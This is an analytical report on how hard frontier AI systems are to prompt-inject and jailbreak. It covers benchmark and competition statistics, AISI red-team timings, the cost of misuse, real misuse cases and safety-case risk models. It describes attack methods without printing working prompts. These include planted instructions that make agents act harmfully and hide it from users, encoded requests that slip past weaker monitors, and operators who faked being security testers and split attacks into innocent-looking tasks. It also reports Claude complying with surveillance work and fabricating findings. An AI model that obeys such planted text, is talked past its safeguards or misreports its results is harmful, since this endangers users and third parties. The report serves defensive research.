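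The age of the attacks is a more serious problem. The benchmark has 4,700 attacks, close to the 4,840 it would have with five for each of 22 models in each of 44 scenarios. So for nearly every model and scenario in the competition, the benchmark includes five attacks that had already beaten that model in that scenario. Each scenario has about 107 attacks, so a tester who picks ten at random has about a 39% chance of including at least one of those five. The benchmark has no such attacks for a model released later, so that model could look more resistant than its predecessors even if a determined person could break it just as easily.

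This bias may be modest, because attacks often work on models other than the one they were written for. Zou and colleagues found that the collection also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition. But developers had months to train their newer models against similar techniques. The researchers planned a private leaderboard to keep developers from tuning their models to the known attacks. Still, a fixed list of attacks can't measure how well a model would resist adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

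The mix of developers may also distort the trend. Claude models were the most resistant in the competition. If they make up more of the recent points on the chart than of the early ones, the average success rate would fall even if no developer had improved.

Comparing successive models from one developer avoids that problem. Anthropic ran three further tests of planted instructions on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a classifier to detect the attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

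| Test | Sonnet 4 alone | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Sonnet 4 with classifier | Sonnet 4.5 with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, messages and shared documents | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Operating a computer by clicking and typing | 25.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Running commands for technical and business tasks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The newer model did better in all three tests, but the first two had only 70 to 110 cases each, and a difference of four cases could easily be chance. The third had 500 cases, so a fall from 47 successful attacks to 20 is hard to explain by chance. Anthropic described the model's resistance as "slightly improved".

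In that third test, adding the classifier to the older model gave much more protection than upgrading to the new model without it. The classifier cut the attack success rate against the older model from 9.4% to 0.8%, and the two models performed almost equally with the classifier in place.

There is fair evidence that attackers who reuse known tricks against agents now fail more often. To find out whether new tricks are harder to invent, researchers need people to develop new attacks against the newer models.

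### A second competition

Gray Swan has since run such a contest, with a harder task for the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The 2026 contest covered only planted instructions. In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. In one, the participant wrote a fake marketing email that had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

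Some attacks succeeded against every model. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and would almost certainly succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The success rates from the first competition, in 2025, and the newer one cannot be compared fairly. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions in 2025, and 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the newer contest. That looks like an eightfold improvement, but it compares sessions with attempts. Only 3.4% of all attempts succeeded in 2025, which suggests almost no change, but that figure includes direct attacks, which were not part of the newer contest. The newer contest also required participants to hide the attack, which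 would lower its success rate even if the models were identical. Human participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues faced a different standard, since the agent had to complete the user's own task as well as the attacker's.

The trend within the newer competition is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. This suggests that participants weren't using up a small stock of weaknesses, since later attempts would then have succeeded less often. However, participants could switch between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the totals.

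They also found families of attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. An attacker who learned one of these would not have to start again for each new target.

Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition is much lower than the 4.7% for a single attack on the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark contains only attacks that have already worked on some model, whereas the competition counted every failed attempt, so the difference doesn't mean that new attacks are weaker.

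The competition was also easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. On the other hand, participants had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust an attack as the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks only. The paper's co-authors included staff from the UK and US government institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the study is not fully independent of those companies.

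In both competitions, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models in the second competition but was also the most vulnerable. Resistance therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable, and probably depends on how much work a developer puts into it.

### Newer models and changing tests

In 2026, a single attack on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time on the ART benchmark, and the rate stayed near zero with a hundred attacks, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of unofficial notes on the model's system card. The notes give single-attack success rates of roughly 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, two slightly older models.

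These numbers aren't a continuation of the earlier series. If they were, Claude Opus 4.6 would be almost four times as easy to attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 4.7%. The newer model may really have been worse, but the notes describe a version of the benchmark with 19 scenarios instead of 44, and the figures for the two older models are approximate. Each of the 19 scenarios also accounts for about five percentage points of the success rate within a hundred attempts.

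The comparison within that one set of results is more reliable because all three models faced the same version of the test. A fall from at least 14% to 0.1% would be a far larger improvement than any in the reports' chart. However, if most of the attacks still dated from 2025, a near-zero rate might mean that the benchmark had become too easy. Zou and colleagues planned to refresh it with attacks from later competitions, which would solve this problem but make results from different years harder to compare.

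Anthropic has also added tests for coding, computer use and web browsing in which the attacker adapts to the model. VentureBeat reports that in computer use, none of 200 adaptive attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it could reason at length first, while the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 85.7%. If that is right, the improvement extends beyond old attacks. But the article seems to have confused two tests elsewhere, so its figures may be unreliable.

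Web browsing has been harder to protect. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a success rate of 1% for an adaptive attacker against Anthropic's browser agent, after the company had improved its classifiers, and describes this as a meaningful risk. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* covers the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The 31% in its title is for an agent without its safeguards, which suggests that the protection depended heavily on the layers around the model. It doesn't show that resistance collapsed between the two tests.

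Other developers publish too little for a comparable series. VentureBeat reports in *Prompt injection measurable security metric one AI developer publishes numbers* that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 used different tests and did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks that arrive through connected services. VentureBeat found no published prompt injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

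*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, August 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in their competition more than a year earlier.

Developers' rankings also depend on how their models are tested. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, which sells security products, tested leading closed models with both single messages and longer conversations. Combining the results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone. A model that leads on the ART benchmark may therefore not be the hardest to attack in a longer conversation.

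## How much harder have frontier systems become to jailbreak?

Some leading AI systems have become much harder to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. An expert who once needed minutes may now need most of a working day. Other systems have improved much less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023, reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tried.

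AISI's tests are the most direct measure of how much effort a jailbreak takes, because they record how long a skilled person took to find one that worked. The success rates in the International AI Safety Reports show only how often a given set of attacks worked.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team at AISI needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and over seven hours to jailbreak the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the primary account of these tests.

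The timings were published too late for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025. The page for the talk is dated 1 December 2025. The Trends Report came out on 18 December, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). The 2026 edition's judgement that attacks have become more difficult therefore doesn't rest on these timings, so they are a useful separate check on it. They aren't completely independent of the series, though, because AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024.

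### Ten minutes and seven hours

In both tests, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The tester found and used an already public vulnerability for the first system but had to develop a new and more complex attack for the second. The chart in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates of 98% for the first attack and 89% for the second.

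An attack counted as a success if the model complied with a high proportion of harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI notes that compliance alone doesn't show how dangerous the answers were, since they might have been inaccurate or too technical for a novice.

The gap between 98% and 89% could matter to an attacker who needs many answers. If failures were independent, an attacker who could ask each of ten questions only once would have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting all ten answers with the first jailbreak, and about a 31% chance (0.89^10) with the second. If the attacker could ask each question twice, the 31% would rise to nearly 90%. AISI describes the two attacks as performing similarly, which is reasonable if the attacker can retry failed questions.

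AISI doesn't name either system or say whether the same company made both. Its testers accessed the models through an API, the interface software developers use. They tested some models before public release, and some with different safeguards from the public version. It's unclear whether either was the case for these two systems.

The comparison also rests on one search per system, so luck affected both times. Suppose, as a rough model, that a tester has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. If two systems were equally hard, the chance that the second search would take at least *r* times as long as the first would be

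1/(1 + *r*)

For *r* = 42, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, this is about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the real difference is very uncertain. Under the same model, a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from 42/19 to 42 × 19, or about 2 to 800. AISI also picked this pair as an example of progress, so it probably shows a larger difference than a typical pair would.

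The UK government announced the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That wording suggests a general pattern, but the figure comes from two systems and one kind of misuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is more careful, limiting the increase to "certain models and categories of harmful requests" and adding that progress "is not universal".

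### What the increase means in money

At an illustrative $200 an hour, ten minutes of an expert's time costs about $33 and seven hours costs $1,400. The cost of a jailbreak rises 42-fold because it started so low, and $1,400 is still less than the price of a decent laptop. Anthropic has offered testers up to 25 times that amount, $35,000, for attacks on its classifiers.

This is only the cost of finding the attack. The average cost of each useful answer is

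*F*/*N* + *v*/*s*

where *F* is the cost of finding the jailbreak, *N* is the number of useful answers that people get from it before the developer blocks it, *v* is the cost of making one request, and *s* is the share of requests that succeed.

Suppose each request takes $1 worth of someone's time and each jailbreak yields 100 useful answers. With AISI's success rates, an answer would cost about $1.35 from the first system and $15.12 from the second, an 11-fold increase. If people shared the jailbreaks and got 10,000 answers from each, the costs would be about $1.02 and $1.26, an increase of about 24%.

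The 42-fold figure is therefore most relevant to a lone attacker who has to find a new jailbreak and keeps it private. People who use a jailbreak that someone else has published are hardly affected by how many hours it took to find, but they are affected by how soon the developer blocks it.

### What expert hours leave out

Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. One problem is that the ten minutes exclude the work of whoever discovered the public vulnerability, whereas the seven hours include inventing a new attack. Part of the difference between the two systems is therefore that a ready-made attack was available for one of them.

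This was still the right comparison for someone who wanted to attack both systems on that day, but it could have changed quickly. If someone had published the seven-hour attack, others might have been able to repeat it in minutes until the developer fixed the weakness.

The time recorded for an attack also leaves out the testers' earlier experience. Davies's team had spent two years attacking the safeguards of most leading developers by the time of the talk. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

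Some testers can also see details that an attacker can't. For the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI had the exact wording of the company's policy and could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. It also saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary user whose request fails has to guess which safeguard blocked it. AISI doesn't state what its testers could see in the two timed tests. If they had similar access, seven hours is too low an estimate for an outsider with the same skills.

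OpenAI restricts or bans some accounts that repeatedly approach its limits on cyber or biological requests, so an outside attacker may have to spend time and money on new ones. A count of expert hours doesn't include this extra time and money.

Automated search can replace much of the expert's time with computing time, and AISI announced in February 2026 that it had a technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human work may therefore become a poorer guide to the total resources a jailbreak requires.

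The last omission is the quality of the answers a jailbroken model gives. However quickly someone finds a jailbreak, it is less useful if it makes the model much less capable, as the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude did.

AISI reports a smaller loss. The universal jailbreaks it has discovered can reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. OpenAI measured the loss directly for one universal jailbreak it had found. It switched off the blocking and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, attempt a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. The model solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it.

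With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak when OpenAI first tried it, and none after OpenAI added further protections. So the attack did almost no damage to the model's abilities, and it was the safeguards that limited the attack's usefulness. However, this result covers only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about, and a developer can usually block an attack once it has a copy.

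### Which systems have become harder to attack

AISI also published three comparisons that show how much the time depends on the company, the request and the attacker's access to the model. The last column below uses the same illustrative rate of $200 an hour.

| What differs | Quicker attack | Slower attack | Ratio | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 | $100 and $1,000 |
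| Type of misuse (same model, other misuse and biological misuse) | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 | $33 and $1,000 |
| Access (an open-weight model and a well-defended closed model) | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 | $67 and $1,000 |

These figures have the same weakness as the original pair because AISI gives only one time for each case. Under the rough model of luck used earlier, two equally hard systems would produce a tenfold difference in a given direction about 9% of the time, so the comparison between companies is weaker evidence than the 42-fold increase. It does agree with AISI's broader finding that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took specialists many hours.

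Differences between companies may also explain part of the 42-fold increase. If a company with weak safeguards made the first system and one with strong safeguards made the second, not all of the increase would be progress over six months. If the difference between the companies were tenfold, as in the table, only about a fourfold increase would remain. If one company made both systems, the whole increase could be progress. AISI's anonymity rule protects the developers that cooperate with it, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which companies made the systems.

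AISI attributes the variation between companies mainly to how much effort and money each has put into building, testing and deploying its defences. It also depends on which products each company chooses to protect most heavily. In the later GPT-5.6 family, for example, OpenAI gave the two more capable models, Sol and Terra, classifiers that read the model's internal activations, but didn't give them to the smallest model, Luna. Luna still has other classifiers, and OpenAI matched the protection to what each model can do. Even so, a jailbreak time measured on Sol might not apply to Luna.

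The largest difference in the table is the 30-fold one between types of misuse within a single model. One reason is that companies often build their extra classifiers for a single category of request. AISI adds that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses. A company can block detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus without annoying many customers, but a strict filter on computer security would block many people trying to protect their own networks.

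OpenAI's own measurements fit this explanation. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, so it missed nearly four times as large a share of the cyber cases. However, the biological and cyber cases may not have been equally difficult.

Protection can be uneven even within one type of misuse. AISI's testers found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

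According to Davies, this unevenness is one reason jailbreaks are hard to follow from outside. A company can accurately report that a new model resists attacks very well, and social media users can show it producing something harmful the same week. The company may have measured biological misuse, while the users tried something that the model's strongest safeguards don't cover.

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix a weakness after release because it no longer controls the copies. In AISI's comparison, the open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak, while a well-defended closed model took 10 minutes for requests outside biology. So for many kinds of harmful request, a closed model may be no harder to attack than an open one, although the closed model's developer can still fix the weakness and close the attacker's account.

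Companies sometimes let customers fine-tune a closed model or use it without certain safeguards, and AISI warns that this can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Jailbreak times measured in the ordinary chat window don't apply to those customers.

### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

AISI has found little evidence so far that jailbreak resistance improves as a by-product of general progress. Davies recalled an early hope that it would, because models would eventually become intelligent enough to recognise a harmful situation and refuse, whatever the user tried.

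AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult graduate-level science questions, with their average resistance to attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan competition. It summarised the relationship as R² = 0.097. To calculate R², a researcher finds the straight line that best predicts resistance from capability, and then computes

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the resistance of model i, ŷ_i is the line's prediction for that model, and ȳ is the average resistance of all the models. If the line predicted every model perfectly, R² would be 1. If it did no better than guessing the average every time, R² would be 0.

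An R² of 0.097 means that capability, as measured by GPQA scores, accounts for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. The correlation is positive, at about 0.31 (the square root of 0.097), so more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant. But capability is of little use for predicting resistance. Knowing it reduces the typical error only to √(1 − 0.097), or about 95%, of its original size. If guesses based on the average were typically wrong by 10 percentage points, guesses that also used GPQA scores would still be wrong by about 9.5.

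The correlation may be due to chance. If capability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur nearly one time in five among about 20 models, roughly the number in the competition.

Capability could still modestly improve resistance despite the weak correlation, because companies differ greatly in how much they spend on safeguards, and these differences could hide the effect. But newer models are usually both more capable and better defended, so the slight upward trend might instead come entirely from the defences. To separate the effects of capability and safeguards, researchers would have to put the same safeguards on models of different ability and attack them all in the same way.

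The competition mostly tested whether agents would break workplace rules, so the R² value is only indirect evidence about the biological requests in AISI's timed tests.

Greater capability can even help the attacker. AISI gives the example of a conversation in a language or code that the main model can read but a weaker monitoring model cannot. The Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4 worked for a similar reason. If a company upgrades its main model but not its monitor, the number of codes that only the main model can read may grow.

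Davies concluded that the large improvements came from deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks. Both the R² value and the pattern in the table support this conclusion. If general intelligence were the main protection, the same model would not take five hours to jailbreak for one kind of request and ten minutes for another.

### Outside tests of newer models in 2026

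AISI's timings end with models released by October 2025. In 2026, OpenAI published summaries of AISI's attacks on two newer families of models. The attacks all concerned cyber misuse, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software, so they can't directly extend the biological-misuse timings.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak elicited forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to earlier safeguards than those customers got, and the released version may have been harder to jailbreak.

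Biological safeguards did better in a separate set of tests on the same model. Persistent expert red-teamers could make the model itself fail, but a classifier caught the jailbreaks that OpenAI considered high priority. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this work took, so we can't tell whether a jailbreak for biological misuse took longer to find than the seven hours AISI reported in 2025.

In July 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, with OpenAI changing the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported before AISI tried again. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the release, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. These jailbreaks did not seem to lower its scores on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

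The long tasks matter because OpenAI's defence relies partly on real cyberattacks being long. The company expects an attacker to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries less about a jailbreak that works for only one. If each exchange needed a new jailbreak, the attack would soon become impractical. AISI's attacks avoided that problem because one method could keep working throughout a long task.

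OpenAI reproduced the specific jailbreaks AISI reported and worked to block them before the release. It did the same with the findings of four private red-teaming organisations, which had tested the system for over a month. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A repair that stops one attack may not stop a close variant, and AISI succeeded again after each round of repairs, which suggests that this happened here.

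It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. "Often within hours" is too vague to compare with six hours, and AISI had detailed access to the newer system's safeguards, which would have made its work faster. Its testers had also attacked the previous model only a few months earlier. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but that figure doesn't measure how long an expert needs to get around them.

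Cyber misuse now seems harder to elicit than the most weakly defended requests were in 2025. It took six hours, 36 times as long as the 10 minutes AISI needed to jailbreak one of that year's well-defended models for requests outside biology. OpenAI had meanwhile built a layered system specifically for cyber requests, so the increase fits Davies's view that targeted investment makes models harder to jailbreak. However, the two models may come from different companies, and AISI doesn't state which non-biological requests it tested in 2025.

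Attack times show no sign of having continued to rise at the earlier rate. Another 42-fold increase after the seven-hour result would have brought the time to 294 hours. The newer figure is six hours, for a different kind of misuse and a model whose maker considered its cyber abilities dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Davies warned in 2025 that attackers improve along with defenders, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries.

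Newer releases don't improve in every respect. When OpenAI tested refusals without the surrounding classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biological requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. In the same tests, Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of the harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI had reduced over-refusal and given up a little resistance in the model itself, relying on other safeguards to make up for it.

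These results are OpenAI's account of AISI's work and may omit details that AISI would have included. But a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily outsiders broke its safeguards, so the basic finding that AISI repeatedly succeeded is credible. Both models come from one developer, and the earlier comparisons between companies give good reason not to assume that Anthropic's or Google's newest systems would take the same time to jailbreak.

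OpenAI claims a larger improvement for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that it began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also cites testing by outsiders to support its broader claim that Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks.

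The 91.5% figure covers attacks OpenAI chose and doesn't measure how hard it is to find a new one. A figure comparable with AISI's would be the number of hours an outside expert needs to find a universal jailbreak for Astra with all its safeguards switched on.

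## Does a costlier jailbreak mean less misuse?

Making jailbreaks harder probably reduces casual misuse of the protected system, but it is far less clear how much it reduces harm overall. People can share a jailbreak, put in the extra effort or switch to another model, and there is little data on how often they do.

### How added cost could prevent harm

AISI recorded jailbreak times of ten minutes and seven hours for two systems released six months apart. Suppose 1,000 people would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak, but only 20 of them would spend seven hours. If the system that was harder to jailbreak replaced the easier one, 980 people would give up. The numbers of people are invented, but the pattern is plausible because many people who want something harmful from a chatbot have little skill or patience.

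A longer search also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If a monitor had a 1% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch someone who needed 15 attempts about 14% of the time and someone who needed 600 attempts almost every time. The developer could then ban the account.

Delay also gives the developer time to patch its safeguards so that a known jailbreak stops working. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what an amateur might pay. An attacker whose project takes weeks would then have to find several jailbreaks.

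But deterring 98% of people doesn't prevent 98% of the harm. The 20 who persist are probably more determined and better organised. If each of them would do 100 times as much harm as each of the 980 who gave up, deterring those 980 would prevent only about a third of the total harm.

### If someone publishes the method

The 980 people gave up because they wouldn't search for seven hours, but they might still spend ten minutes following someone else's instructions. If each of the 20 had a 5% chance of publishing the method, the chance that at least one did so would be

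1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Without a patch, the expected number of people who got through would be 20 + 980 × 0.64, or about 650. If each had only a 1% chance of publishing, the expected number would be about 200.

How much a patch helps depends on how quickly it comes. If the 980 would have made their attempts at random times over a year, about three of them could use a published jailbreak that worked for one day, and about 80 could use one that worked for a month. In practice, news of a working jailbreak might lead more people to try at once, so even a short delay in patching could matter more than in this example. A jailbreak that a small group shares privately may also keep working for much longer than a published one.

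### Paying the price or going elsewhere

Seven hours of expert work is not much for a criminal group or an intelligence service. Their members may already have the skills, and they can divide the work and reuse the resulting jailbreak.

Someone without those resources can look for a weaker target. AISI needed only 20 minutes to jailbreak one open-weight model, and often no jailbreak is needed. In the Second Key Update, Bengio cited analyses that found numerous open-weight models already modified to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stronger safeguards on a closed system would do little to prevent this kind of misuse unless that system offered something the modified models lacked.

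Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. A safeguard on a new closed model may therefore keep its newest abilities from someone willing to switch for only about that long. Switching can be difficult, though. They note that removing a harmful model from hosting sites creates a significant barrier for many casual users, although motivated people can still find copies.

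### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a group getting past safeguards. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002, which it describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

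The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, and by using software that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. Such tasks are hard to refuse, and the false claim about their employer made refusal harder still, because real security testers send the same requests.

Anthropic doesn't report how long the operators took to find an approach that worked. But the group had already built a system that ran many copies of Claude at once, connected them to hacking tools and kept track of the results over several days. A few more hours spent on a jailbreak would have added little to that effort.

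Monitoring worked better than refusal here, but the campaign's sustained activity triggered detection late. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no human could match. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

It is hard to tell how much harm these measures prevented. The group might have broken into more organisations if Anthropic had not stopped it, but Claude's errors also limited its success. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

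Outsiders have good reasons to question parts of the account. Anthropic named no victims and didn't give its evidence that a state was behind the attack. It also left out technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other defenders could have used to look for the same group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and timing of requests, but didn't publish the underlying data. The group relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools, so it is unclear how much Claude added to what skilled people could already do with them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since its report recommends AI for cyber defence.

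These doubts don't affect the main point about safeguards, because a company has little reason to invent a case in which attackers talked its model into helping them.

### Later evidence from real misuse

Anthropic has since published data on a larger group of attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score that combined who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage was possible. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

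Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Successfully deterring low-risk attackers could produce the same rise. Suppose that 33 of 100 accounts are of medium or higher risk, and that stronger safeguards drive away 41 of the 67 low-risk ones. The share of accounts at medium or higher risk would rise from 33% to 56% (33 of 59) with no new dangerous attackers. The 832 accounts can't settle the question, because the researchers chose them for the detail available about each, not as a representative sample.

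The same data cast some doubt on the idea that the people who get past safeguards are mostly skilled. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. Some unskilled people therefore do get through, but those who gave up after a few prompts are unlikely to appear in either report, so it is impossible to tell how many others the safeguards stopped.

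Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail on which safeguards worked. It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, chosen because they were notable or new. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" across three surveillance cases linked to Chinese security bodies. In one, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

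In another case, Claude refused to write propaganda or explicit profiles of people for two units linked to Iranian security agencies, but it built many of their surveillance tools, including a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. The request for the extension looks much like ordinary programming, so making jailbreaks harder would not necessarily have stopped it.

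Bans also had mixed results. Anthropic banned 16 accounts in the Iranian case. In another case, a consultant who was probably working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system was running on local computers with local AI models, so the ban didn't affect it.

Other attackers avoided the cost of bans by using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Criminals affiliated with the group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the victim pays for the attack and their account comes under suspicion.

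Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in this period, which involved illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers). It notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Deterrence may explain the low misuse, but so may fewer users, missed cases, or attackers who found the older models good enough. One extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, but kept attacking other targets with stolen keys.

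According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic also said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models have stronger safeguards in that area. As with the cyber cases, the company can count only the attempts it blocked.

### From red-teaming hours to a risk estimate

Developers need a way to decide whether a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find is hard enough. One approach is a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, or that its safeguards stop malicious users from getting that help from a capable model.

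Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, worked out an example of the argument from safeguards. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work.
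3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The developer adds that time whenever a red-teamer would have lost one.
4. The developer puts the results into a model of how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed.

The expected harm per year is

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R with the protected AI system available and again without it. The difference is the risk that the system adds.

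Red-teaming enters through *p*(*t*). Suppose an attacker can make *Q* useful requests per day and needs *r* answers. Without safeguards, this takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after

*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

days, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards for all *r* requests.

For example, suppose a project needs 90 answers and an attacker can get three per day, so it takes 30 days without safeguards. If the share of attackers who persist for at least *t* days is e^(−*t*/30), 37% would finish. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find would add about one working day, and 36% would still finish. If every answer needed a new seven-hour search, the searches would add 79 working days, and fewer than 3% would finish.

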